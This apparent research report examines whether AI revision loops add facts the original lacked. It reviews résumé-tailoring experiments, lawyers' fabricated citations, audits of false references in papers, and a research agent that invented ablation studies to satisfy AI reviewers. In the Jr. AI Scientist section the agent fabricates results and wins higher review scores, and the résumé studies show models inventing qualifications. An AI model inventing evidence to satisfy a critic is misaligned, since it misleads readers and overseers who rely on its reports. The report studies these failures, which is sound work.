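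Faithfulness and completeness can conflict. The easiest way to fix a sentence with one wrong detail is to delete the whole sentence, which also removes any key fact in it. Two earlier methods that corrected only for faithfulness lowered completeness by 2.6 and 3.6 points. But feedback on completeness alone raised both scores, completeness from 46.4 to 62.0 and faithfulness from 78.0 to 80.4.

Since the average faithfulness score rose, either the added sentences were more faithful on average than the old ones, or the reviser also corrected some old ones. The study doesn't report how often the new claims were supported, which would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the results show no sign that asking for missing facts made the summaries less faithful overall.

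This is probably because the feedback named the missing facts and the reviser could read the document, so we can learn little from the result about requests that can't be met.

ReFeed trains the reviser to question feedback before using it. The trained reviser scored 2.6 points higher on faithfulness and 4.0 points higher on completeness than one that received the same combined feedback but accepted it without question. This fits the idea that a reviser should be free to reject a criticism, although the training also covered other skills, such as balancing competing goals.

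Models closely follow a list of missing items. RefineBench reports that about 10% of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some kind of refinement. Each problem in its own test has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones an answer satisfies. When models had to work out for themselves what to improve, they barely improved over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When they received the items they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and finished at 98.4%.

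RefineBench's result is impressive, but the feedback could tell the model what a good answer contains. For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers then edited it. The same checklist determined the final score, so a law essay that met every item could cite a case that doesn't exist and lose no marks, unless an item concerned that citation. RefineBench shows that strong models satisfy nearly every item on such a list. Testing whether they would invent things to do so would require a list with some unsatisfiable requests.

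Asking for more detail can even make an answer more accurate if the model can work the detail out. Javaji and colleagues gave models hard mathematics problems and, in one condition, repeatedly told them to "Elaborate on each step with more detail". By the twelfth turn, Llama-3.1-8B got about 82% of the answers right, compared with about 34% for "Improve it", about 44% for "Make it better" and no more than 16% for "Refine it". A model that can do the mathematics can in principle work out the missing steps of a derivation, much as it can find facts in a document it can read.

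The 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model on problems the researchers chose for their difficulty. A Gemini model did the marking, using the correct solution and receiving all 12 turns together. The size of the gain may depend on how the marking was done, so the comparison between instructions is more useful than the exact figure.

### When nobody checks the additions

The same study shows that a loop can add a lot of text without improving anything. When repeatedly asked to make a scientific idea "more novel and surprising", Llama-3.1-8B ended with a text more than 16 times as long as its first, but less than a tenth of the phrases in its last turn were new. Claude Sonnet 4's text grew about fourfold, and the model kept producing new phrases. Another model rated the ideas for qualities like novelty and feasibility, but the study didn't count how many of the factual claims in the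 longer texts were true.

Repeated revision often broke code. Under one prompt, Claude passed the tests on 90% of problems on its first turn, but by the fourth turn the pass rates of the best models had often fallen close to zero. The set-up probably made this worse, because from the second turn on, the model saw only its own last output, y(t), and a short instruction, c(t), not the original task, x. Without the task, a model can't check its changes against what the user asked for, and a model revising a résumé this way couldn't check them against the original facts.

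CorrectBench includes RATT, a method whose prompts explicitly instruct the model to add detail. The model drafts an answer, searches for related text and revises. The revision prompt instructs it to correct errors and add any necessary details it finds missing, to make the answer "more plausible according to the related text". A later prompt has it merge two answers into one that is "richer in detail". The revision prompt at least ties the additions to retrieved text, but the merge relies on a supplementary answer that may contain details the model invented.

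Tie and colleagues scored only whether the final answer was right or the code worked. In one of their examples, the model has to find the value of (2x + 5)² when x is 3, and an answer of 121 counts as correct even if the model surrounds it with invented facts. On this measure, RATT raised the average score on a set of mathematics problems from 75.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it from 80.8% to 79.6% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

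CorrectBench also includes a case in which a critic approved an irrelevant draft. The question asked for the degree of a polynomial, but under Self-Refine the model wrote code that adds three cars in a parking lot to two more that arrive. The model judged the code correct in its feedback and answered 5, when the right answer was 4. On average, though, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting figure is lower than random guessing would give on a four-option test, so part of the gain may come from fixing problems with how the models gave their answers. Another method, Reflexion, lost 11 points on HotpotQA without its search tool and gained 7 with it.

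Gooding and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for "clear, specific and actionable" improvements to 22 public Google documents and left the choice of changes to them. Professional editors also suggested changes to five of the documents. The models' most common verbs included "add", "include" and "explain", while the editors were much more likely to use "remove", "rewrite" or "replace". The researchers filtered out suggestions that were too similar to earlier ones, so the mix may differ from what the models would propose on their own.

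Some of the suggestions would be hard for a reviser to follow. One document mentioned a cloud storage platform, and Gemini suggested specifying which platform "you use". This looks like good editorial advice, but a model with only the document couldn't follow it. GPT-4o suggested only changing the phrase to "cloud-based storage platform", which any reviser could do.

In the second part of the study, the models applied their own suggestions in ten batches of five. Raters judged each edit's correctness, meaning whether it followed the instruction. If the instruction was to name the platform, an edit that named one at random would have counted as correct. Raters also compared each revised document with the original and gave a single rating for clarity, consistency, accuracy and relevance together, but they couldn't have known which platform the author had used.

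Of the three models, Claude carried out its edits most correctly and inserted by far the most text, but its documents received the lowest ratings. Across the models, larger insertions went with lower ratings and larger deletions with higher ones. So readers don't always prefer the fuller version, though the judges in the Self-Refine experiments often did. Long insertions that received low ratings weren't necessarily false; they may just have been tedious or out of place.

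### Are critics under pressure to find something?

Designers often tell critics to be specific, as in the Self-Refine examples and the instructions for the Google documents. These are prompts rather than training, and they reward a critic for being specific only in the sense that a vague comment fails to meet the instruction.

Some prompts require the model to find a fixed number of faults. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) proposes several procedures for reducing hallucination in industrial uses of language models. One has the model write a draft, identify exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, and revise the draft to address all three. The fixed number is meant to stop the critic from replying that everything is fine, as ChatGPT did on 94% of the mathematics problems.

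When a prompt asks for three flaws and the draft has only one, the critic has to come up with two more. The easiest complaint about almost any text is that it could say more, and the reviser then has to fix a gap that may not matter or that it can't fill. A safer prompt would ask for up to three flaws and let the critic report none.

*CriticAL* (2024) offers more direct evidence that the kind of critique affects what a reviser adds. Here a language model criticises a "draft" that is a statistical model. One experiment used artificial data, so the researchers knew that the first model lacked one relevant variable, the floor of the building. An ordinary language-model critic led the reviser to add irrelevant variables, such as county and soil, as well as relevant ones. The CriticAL critic had to express each objection as a statistic comparing the model with the data, and its critiques led to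 fewer and better-targeted changes.

In this report's terms, the first critique was ungrounded and the second was grounded. The comparison is useful because it varies the critique and examines what the revision adds. However, a spurious variable in a regression is very different from an invented citation, and comparing two critics can't show what the reviser would have added without one.

### How often are criticisms unfounded?

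A false criticism can lead a reviser to invent material to satisfy it. Suppose a reviewer says that a paper fails to compare its method with a standard one, when the comparison is in the appendix. A careful author will point to the appendix, but an AI reviser may believe the reviewer. Reviewer comments have led such systems to report experiments that they never ran.

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucinated review claim as one that the paper under review contradicts or fails to support, such as a false report that a comparison is missing, a wrong number, or an assumption that the paper never makes. Opinions about whether the work is interesting don't count. To build a test, the researchers had a language model insert errors of known types into human-written reviews. The set covers about 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews.

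The researchers planted those errors, so their number doesn't measure how often reviewers make them. To estimate a natural rate, Lin and colleagues had annotators examine 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024. The annotators found 20 hallucinations, or fewer than two per hundred reviews. This is a small sample from one conference, and it doesn't give a rate for AI critics, because the study didn't collect reviews known to come from AI and count the errors in them.

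It's hard to say how much worse AI critics are. Bai and colleagues wrote that their model's critiques were "often" inaccurate but gave no number, and the model dates from 2022. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models wrote detailed feedback on incomplete manuscripts. If a model comments in detail on an experiment section that is missing, those comments are clearly not based on the text it read.

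Having another general-purpose model check the criticism only partly solves the problem. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether a whole review contained a planted error 58% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. It caught 89% of the altered reviews but also wrongly flagged many sound ones. It was 80% accurate on single sentences. Qwen3-32B, trained specifically for the task, reached 90% on whole reviews.

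On the real NeurIPS reviews, the trained detector found all 20 hallucinations but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest. If the 20 were all in different reviews, it raised about 250 false alarms, or more than 12 for every hallucination. Some false alarms occurred when a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector took the exaggeration to be the reviewer's own.

### Asking 20,000 reviewers to be more specific

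In the largest experiment on requests for specificity, the revisers were human. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that commented on peer reviews at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The agent mainly asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific and better justified. It could also point out parts of the paper that a reviewer had overlooked, or ask for a politer tone. Reviewers could ignore its comments.

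The researchers chose at random which reviews would receive feedback. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group. Because the groups were random, the difference of 14 words is due to the feedback. Reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback added about 80 words on average, but that figure partly reflects who chose to update, since keen reviewers may write more anyway.

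In a study by Thakkar and colleagues, two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. They judged which version was clearer, more specific and more useful to authors. All the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Thakkar and colleagues report no check on whether the added details were true.

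In one example, the request worked as intended. A reviewer had written only that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. The agent asked why this was a problem and suggested giving concrete examples. The new comment discusses two earlier papers that go beyond the assumption and cites a specific appendix in one of them. The reviewer could open those papers or remember having read them. A model without search could only have answered the same request from memory, and its answer might have looked just as good to the two judges.

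In another example, the reviewer copied the agent's suggested questions into the review word for word. The review became more specific, but the new detail came from the agent, not from the reviewer's own knowledge. Copying a question does little harm, but if the agent had suggested a fact, a reviser that copied it would have presented the agent's guess as its own claim.

The agent could say that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it, so it rarely made such comments. It could ask for more detail without quoting anything, and the vast majority of its comments were such requests.

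## Does AI rewriting add facts the original lacked?

AI rewriting does add facts the original lacked, and very often when a model tailors a résumé to a particular job. Apart from experiments, the most detailed evidence comes from a few court cases in which lawyers had to explain how false citations got into their filings. Studies of published papers have found far more false references, but they could draw only on the finished texts.

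### Sixty résumés and a plain prompt

Takano gave each of ten synthetic résumés two job descriptions. One job suited the candidate fairly well, with about 75% of its requirements matching the résumé, and the other was a stretch, at about 45%. Each résumé came with a claim sheet listing its claims and a list of plausible qualifications the candidate lacked. Takano also planted a trap in every job description, a requirement the candidate didn't meet.

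Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote each résumé for each job three times under three conditions, for a total of 180 runs. The plain prompt neither encouraged nor forbade invention. The prohibition condition added strict rules to that prompt against unsupported additions, upgraded qualifiers, recasting experience as work in another field, and covering up gaps. In the human-check condition, the model received the plain prompt, and a person then corrected its output against the claim sheet.

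Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, compared every rewrite with the original résumé and the two lists. It recorded a "finding" for each invented, inflated or less carefully qualified claim.

| Condition | Outputs with at least one finding | Findings per output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Plain prompt with a written prohibition | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Plain prompt followed by a human check | 75.0% | 2.82 |
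| Plain prompt, Claude Fable 5 | 90.0% | 4.65 |

The last row is a small extra test of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, with one rewrite for each of the 20 pairs of résumé and job. The model made fewer changes of this kind per résumé and never invented a name, but it still added unsupported claims to most résumés. With only 20 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

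Under the plain prompt, 237 of the 408 findings were new claims with no basis in the résumé. In 6 of the 60 outputs, the model also invented personal details. Takano had left names and contact details off the résumés for privacy, and the model sometimes filled the space with a fictional name, though nobody had asked for one. Apparently, a visible gap can be enough to make a model invent details.

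Takano read 20 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts and, after rechecking the disagreements, concluded that the judge had been right about 18. The doubtful cases were all on the border between rewording and embellishment, so the counts for individual categories are approximate. But the judge would have to be much less accurate for its errors to overturn the result of 58 outputs out of 60.

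### Did the job description prompt the inventions?

The traps give some evidence that a qualification the candidate lacked was much more likely to appear in the rewritten résumé if the employer had asked for it. For 19 of the 20 pairs, the trap was on the list of things the candidate lacked, so the judge could tell when a rewrite claimed it. Before the human check, about 27 of the 57 rewrites for these pairs (47%) claimed the trap. All the other absent qualifications on the lists appeared only about 20 times in total.

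This comparison is imperfect because Takano deliberately chose tempting traps and didn't test the same qualification with and without a request. The model was most likely to claim a trap qualification close to something the candidate had actually done. For example, it turned marketing experience into employer-branding strategy.

Candidates with two careers may be at particular risk. Four of the résumés combined two specialties, and the model inflated more roles and responsibilities the further apart the specialties were. In 12 rewrites of each résumé, it made 12 such changes for a designer who also did front-end programming and 36 for a German lawyer who also worked in localisation (adapting products for other countries). It rewrote the lawyer's legal practice as leadership of localisation programmes. But with only one résumé at each distance, the pattern could reflect those particular résumés.

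Every condition included a job description, so the experiment had no neutral rewrite. A job description also differs from a critique because it doesn't mention the draft, so the model has to work out what is missing. A critique such as "there is no evidence of employer-branding experience" would make the gap more obvious. That might lead the model to invent more, or it might make it more likely to state that the candidate has no such experience.

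### What the prohibition and the human check missed

The prohibition cut findings by 86% and left no invented names or dropped qualifiers. This suggests that the model could usually tell which details had no basis in the résumé, and had added them anyway when the prompt didn't forbid it. The rewrites kept 99.2% of the original claims, compared with 97.6% under the plain prompt, so the reduction didn't come from cutting content. Still, half the outputs contained at least one finding. Most of the remaining findings (40) were new unsupported claims, which the prompt explicitly forbade.

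The human reviewer had different weaknesses, as these counts from the 60 checked outputs show.

| Kind of finding | Example or meaning | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | A fictional name | 6 | 0 |
| Listed absence | A certificate or tool the candidate is known to lack | 47 | 14 |
| Altered claim | A real role, responsibility or figure made more impressive | 94 | 34 |
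| Dropped qualifier | "Basic" or "prototype" removed | 22 | 10 |
| New unsupported claim | Any other addition with no basis in the résumé | 244 | 111 |

The reviewer caught every invented name but missed nearly half of the dropped qualifiers and new claims. A strange name at the top of a résumé is easy to notice, but a sentence that has lost the word "basic" still reads well, so the reviewer has to compare it with the original to see the change. The check also introduced a finding into one previously clean output.

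The reviewer did better on the traps, leaving them in 1 of 57 rewrites, compared with 3 of 57 under the prohibition. This may be because the checking procedure ended with a comparison against the job's requirements, so the reviewer was looking for exactly the additions that the job description had encouraged.

Of the checked outputs, 75% still had a finding, compared with 50% of those written under the prohibition, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Takano proposes combining checking with the prohibition but didn't test this.

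### Why the least accurate résumés scored highest

The judge also rated how well each résumé matched the job, on a scale from 1 to 5, without considering accuracy. The plain prompt scored 4.88, the human check 4.75 and the prohibition 4.55. Takano attributes part of the plain prompt's score to invented qualifications. If a job requires employer-branding experience, a résumé that falsely claims it looks like a better fit than one that leaves it out.

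A loop that used this score to choose which draft to keep would therefore tend to favour drafts with more invented details. The differences were small, though, and nearly all the scores were close to the maximum. Takano also didn't compare the judge's quality ratings with human ratings.

The study's single author was the only reviewer and also checked the judge's accuracy. Another reviewer might miss more or less. The reviewer had one advantage that few recruiters would have, a complete list of the candidate's true claims and likely false ones. Candidates checking their own résumés would know more than any claim sheet could list, but might be tempted to leave in a flattering mistake.

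### Layers of defence

Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, tested a résumé system with five defences. One is a set of rules in the prompt, such as not to create new employers or change educational details. Another gives the model the release dates of technologies, so it doesn't say someone used a tool before it existed. A pattern-matching program looks for 257 cloud-computing services and restores the original text if a rewrite introduces a new cloud provider. A counter checks for lost jobs and bullet points. A critic model can reject the rewrite and send feedback for another attempt.

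They tested different combinations on 25 synthetic résumés, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, at its least random setting. The job descriptions were designed to encourage invention.

| Defences in use | Detected faults in 25 résumés |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Prompt rules only | 0 |
| Prompt rules and release dates | 3 |
| The above and the cloud-service program | 2 |
| The above and the counter | 4 |
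| All five, including the critic | 3 |

Without defences, 55 of the 62 faults were cloud services from a provider that the candidate's original job description didn't mention. Some of the zeros behind these totals are automatic, because the program that removes these additions also counts them and can't find any once it has removed them, as Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge. But the prompt rules were also tested alone, without that removal, so the fall from 55 to none in that test is a real measurement.

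The perfect score from prompt rules can't be compared directly with Takano's 50%, because the two studies counted different things. The fabrication detector in *Grounded Optimization* checks only for changed company names and job titles, so it would miss an invented claim that a candidate had "reduced API latency by 90%". Indukuri and Agrawal themselves describe invented figures as the hardest kind of fabrication to detect afterwards. They think the few fabrications their detector found with all five defences were harmless changes of title, such as "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst", though a recruiter might disagree.

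They also argue that prompt rules aren't enough for weaker models or more random settings. This is plausible, but their tests compared all five defences with none, and never the prompt rules alone. The full system reduced detected faults per résumé from 5.36 to 0.04 with GPT-4o-mini and from 4.44 to 0.12 with Llama-3.1-8B, but the automatic zeros account for most of the drop. References to technology that was too new for the job are more informative, because a separate detector counts them. With GPT-4.1-nano and all the defences on, these rose from one at the least random setting to four at the most random. In a test at the most random setting, the model rewrote a bank analyst's 2017–2019 job to include vector databases for semantic search, which Indukuri and Agrawal date to 2022.

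The critic is the most relevant part because it turns the system into a critique-then-revise loop. It checks whether the rewritten résumé has lost content, fits the job and is likely to score better in applicant-tracking software, which employers use to screen résumés. It doesn't check for unsupported additions, and the last two checks could encourage them. Detected faults went from four to three with the critic, so there is no sign that it increased them. But with so few faults and such narrow detectors, it could easily have led to inventions that nobody counted.

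### Three lawyers' drafts

In the court cases, lawyers used models to work on real documents, without a formal critique. One asked a model to improve a draft, another asked for supporting cases while revising a colleague's draft, and a third asked for a properly formatted citation.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California employment appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer told the court that he had written the first drafts of his briefs and "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. He used other AI systems to check the results for errors and filed them without reading them. In its September 2025 opinion, reprinted in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. It fined him $10,000.

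Most of the cases he cited were real, but the quotations were made up. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* at length on when a party may make a second motion for summary judgment (a request to decide a case without a trial), but the real decision never mentions summary judgment.

If the lawyer's account is accurate, the inventions most likely entered during the rewrite. But the court's opinion doesn't include the first drafts or his instructions to ChatGPT, and the court says more generally that he used AI tools to draft the briefs. So we can't count how many quotations the rewrite added, or tell whether he asked for more legal authority or only for better prose. The other AI systems didn't prevent the errors, and the court doesn't explain whether those systems missed the errors or he ignored their warnings.

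The record is clearer in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit against the former head of Alabama's prison system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), one defence lawyer drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. A partner returned them with new citations he had got by asking ChatGPT for cases to support two legal points. One point was that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, can continue while the parties dispute other parts of it.

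Five citations across the two motions were false. There is a real case named *United States v. Baker*, but it concerned a criminal sentence, not discovery, and the citation gave the wrong volume and page. The lawyer who had written the drafts checked the partner's changes for grammar and typos but not for accuracy, because he didn't normally check citations his supervisors added. Another partner briefly scanned one of the motions and replied within about fifteen minutes. The court publicly reprimanded all three lawyers and removed them from the case.

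In this case, false citations entered during revision, after a request for evidence. But the reviser was a human who used ChatGPT as a source of case law, much as Naboulsi's prompts asked for citations directly. The law firm later paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and it found no other fabrications. This fits the partner's statement that he had used AI without verifying the citations on only these two occasions.

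The smallest request was in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by music publishers. Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer for Anthropic, gave Claude a link to a real statistics article and asked for a properly formatted citation. She told the court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that Claude had returned the correct journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Colleagues opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the point and corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed the wrong title and authors.

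Claude introduced other errors while formatting. It changed "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation" and the company name "Windward Environmental" to "Lower Windward Environmental".

A request to format a citation can also require a model to supply facts. To write a full citation from a link, the model has to open the page or already know the title and authors. The declaration doesn't state whether Claude could open the link. If Claude couldn't, the lawyer had unknowingly asked for something it couldn't do, even though she had the right article.

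Dukanovic called the error an honest citation mistake, but in Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers accused Anthropic of downplaying false information in a sworn statement. The court, in an order quoted by Libertarian Guide, called the issue serious but "not quite so grave as it at first appeared". The article was real and relevant, unlike in cases where a lawyer cites an authority that doesn't exist. But Claude invented a title and authors for it, and human checking didn't catch them.

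### False references in published papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, began counting false references after a chatbot added one to his own writing. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (roughly, "Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that he had used the chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He checked the citations through several rounds of revision, but a journal editor then questioned one, and the paper it cited turned out not to exist.

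Topaz then led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine. *The Lancet* published the results in May 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

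In a second large study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher figure, estimating that papers from 2025 in PubMed Central and three preprint collections contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. (This isn't the Zhao group that tested the length of biographies.) The researchers looked up the titles of 111 million references in large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they couldn't match. Some real references always fail to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. That failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models.

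The data ended in August 2025, and the estimate assumes the trend continued to the end of the year. By then the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social science and law papers. Most affected papers had only a small share of false references, so a few wholly fabricated papers can't explain the rise.

The two studies' counts for PubMed Central differ sharply. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 false references there in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. The methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team put suspicious references through several layers of checks and had people validate the results, a procedure that may miss many false ones. Zhao's estimate is based on excess failures to match references, so nobody has to confirm individual cases, but it would also include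 real references if they had become harder to match for some other reason. Both studies show a steep rise, and I trust that rise more than either total.

Smaller studies point the same way:

- Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the proceedings of four computing conferences. They found no references with titles that didn't exist in 2021, but 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers.
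- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers on computing education. At one conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.
- In the Netherlands, the share of articles citing publications that don't exist has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

### Why the counts can't identify the stage

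The steps behind a published paper may include an AI-written draft, a round of polishing, a reply to reviewers and a tidying of the reference list. A false reference looks the same whichever step introduced it. The authors may also have copied it from another source, since false references spread from paper to paper and can end up in Google Scholar. Bienz and colleagues point out that they can't prove AI produced any particular reference they found.

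Authors' AI disclosures don't help much. All four conferences required them, and no paper disclosed using AI to generate citations. One paper contained a real reference whose web address showed that it had come from ChatGPT, although its authors had disclosed using AI only for grammatical edits. They may have asked for a source separately, or the model may have added one while correcting the grammar.

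Zhao and colleagues found that papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more false references. This supports the view that language models are behind much of the rise, but a model that drafts a paper and one that only polishes it can leave similar signs. Topaz says his audit established that the problem exists but didn't establish its cause. He suspects paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and weak checks at journals as well as AI.

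Errors in references to real works complicate the counts further. If the citation that Claude formatted for Anthropic's lawyers had appeared in a research paper, a search for its title would have found nothing. A study could then have counted it as a reference to a non-existent work, even though the author had read the right article and got its title wrong only in the last few minutes of editing.

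Earlier versions of a paper can help narrow down when a false reference first appeared. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the false references remained. Those references were already in the preprints, so the journal's reviewers couldn't have prompted them. This percentage measures how often false references remain after peer review, not how often authors add new ones while answering reviewers. To measure that, researchers would have to check the references that appear only in the published version.

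## What happens when a reviewer asks for missing evidence?

The developers of Jr. AI Scientist, a research system from the University of Tokyo, saw reviews lead directly to made-up evidence. When an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies (tests that remove or change one part of a method at a time to see how much it matters), the system often invented some, and the review score then went up. The developers could watch the text change, whereas a finished paper doesn't show when made-up evidence was added.

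### How Jr. AI Scientist writes and revises

The system starts from a published paper and its code. It looks for a weakness, proposes an improvement and runs experiments until its version beats the original. It then runs ablation studies on the new method, so it has some real ablation results when it starts writing.

The writing agent is a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It receives the original paper, the code for the new method and summaries of the experiments. It writes the method section first, then the rest of the draft.

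The system then repeats a stage called reflection three times. In each round, the agent revises the paper in response to feedback on its logic, formatting and figures, and to reviews from AI reviewers running on GPT-4o. The feedback on logic covers whether the citations and results support the text and whether each section has enough content. Finally, the agent trims the paper to about eight pages.

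### Ablation studies that nobody ran

One of the reviewers' complaints was that "validation through thorough ablation studies is insufficient". A human researcher could run more ablations, but the writing agent had no way to run new experiments during the writing phase. It could honestly have reported any real ablations missing from the draft, or stated that there were no others. Instead, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, it often added non-existent ablation studies to the next revision.

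The AI reviewers could not detect invented results because they read the manuscript, in one case with its figures, but not the files that record the experiments. A table of plausible invented numbers looks just like a real one, and it also resolves the reviewer's complaint. Someone has to open the result files and look for each experiment to find the invention, as the developers did for the papers they released. The developers suggest building reviewing agents that can also read the code and data.

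Human reviewers could easily miss these inventions too. In the released papers, the made-up experiments appeared in the ablations and further analysis rather than in the main results, which readers check most closely.

Some requests were beyond the whole system, not just the writing agent. The developers submitted earlier papers to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI authors and AI reviewers. The reviewers praised the comprehensive ablation studies but wanted comparisons with more methods. The developers agreed but concluded that choosing other methods and reproducing them accurately was still too hard for autonomous systems.

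Higher scores didn't mean more accurate papers. The developers had the system write 18 papers, six from each of three published ones, and scored them with DeepReviewer, a separate AI reviewer. For one of the three, the version they judged best scored 6 out of 10, while others scored 6.25 and 6.5. They found more false numbers and claims in the higher-scoring versions. They don't report how many, and the score differences are small, but the pattern matches Takano's résumés, where the versions with the most invented details scored highest.

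### Two remedies

The developers first added "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" to the agent's instructions for cases where feedback asked for a new experiment, a comparison with data the agent didn't have or an impossible analysis. They also gave it a readable, structured summary of the real results that described each setting and its outcome in detail.

The summary was particularly important because, even with the ban, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough correct information about the experiments. One possible reason is that the ban, as quoted, didn't say what to write instead, such as a placeholder or a reply that there were no such results. With a good summary, the agent could answer the reviewer by reporting ablations that the system had already run.

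Even after both remedies, at least two of the three released papers describe extra experiments that never took place. The developers don't trace these to particular reviews, so the agent may have invented them in the first draft.

During reflection, the agent also sometimes gave references the wrong authors or added nonexistent papers to the bibliography. The developers then made it fetch every new or changed reference from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Sometimes the agent created a new bibliography file and cited that instead, so they told it to use only the verified file.

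Searching for references worked better than the remedies for missing experiments, because a search can find a real reference but can't produce the result of an experiment nobody ran. None of the three released papers cites a non-existent work. The new references were sometimes irrelevant, though, because the agent had read only summaries based on their abstracts.

All of this comes from the developers' account. They write that the agent "often" invented ablations, but don't report how many reviews asked for ablations or how many revisions contained invented ones. They also didn't compare these revisions with neutral rewrites or measure the effect of each remedy separately. A more direct test would deliberately ask for things the system can't supply, as Jha and colleagues did with citations in Paper Pilot.

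Even so, this is more direct evidence about critiques than the counts of false references in published papers. The inventions appeared in the revision after the reviewer's complaint and matched what the reviewer had asked for. If the model simply added errors at a steady rate, we wouldn't particularly expect it to add ablation studies at that point.

### How human authors and GPT-4 answered reviewers

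Human authors can answer a request for evidence without adding any. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) traced how computer science authors handled 196 reviewer comments. They addressed 78% of the comments, but for 28% they only replied to the reviewer and left the paper unchanged.

Authors were least likely to revise their papers when the request probably needed new experiments. They made revisions for 32% of requests to compare a method with an earlier one and 33% of requests to try it on another task or dataset. They made revisions for 67% of requests to discuss a related paper, though there were only about 13 such requests.

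D'Arcy and colleagues then had GPT-4 write its own edits in response to 85 comments that authors had answered by editing the text. GPT-4 could read the paper but not the authors' notes or data. Two of the researchers compared GPT-4's edits with the authors' edits.

| Feature of the edits | GPT-4 | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Did exactly what the reviewer asked | 94% | 68% |
| Reused the reviewer's wording | 48% | 4% |
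| Promised to deal with part of the comment elsewhere | 21% | 6% |
| Contained technical details, or placeholders for them | 38% | 53% |

GPT-4 almost never suggested that the reviewer was wrong. One human author, asked whether the paper used too much of its data for training, added that the split was standard. Such answers are useful because reviewers sometimes complain about faults that a paper doesn't have. The difference between GPT-4 and human authors may be larger than the table shows, because the comparison left out comments that authors had answered without editing the paper.

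GPT-4 lacked the information needed to address 49% of the comments. For these, the researchers judged the human edit more comprehensive in 40% of cases and GPT-4's in 19%. When the paper and general knowledge were enough, they judged GPT-4's edit more comprehensive in 31% of cases and the human edit in 19%.

We can't tell from the study how often GPT-4 invented the missing details, because the prompt allowed it to use placeholders or "fill in reasonable guesses". The researchers didn't check whether the edits were correct, and counted placeholders, guesses and real details all as technical details.

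Two of their examples illustrate such guesses. When a reviewer wanted more information about the hardware, GPT-4 wrote that the experiments had used NVIDIA Tesla V100 chips. When another wanted tests on noisy or blurred input, GPT-4 wrote that the paper also investigated these. Unless the papers already contained this information, GPT-4 guessed at a fact in the first edit and described a test in the second that it had no evidence anyone had run. The prompt allowed GPT-4 to guess, so these edits can't show what it would have done without that permission.

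### Invented or misattributed?

An unsupported number may be a real result that the writer attached to the wrong experiment, rather than an invented one. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens in papers by AI agents.

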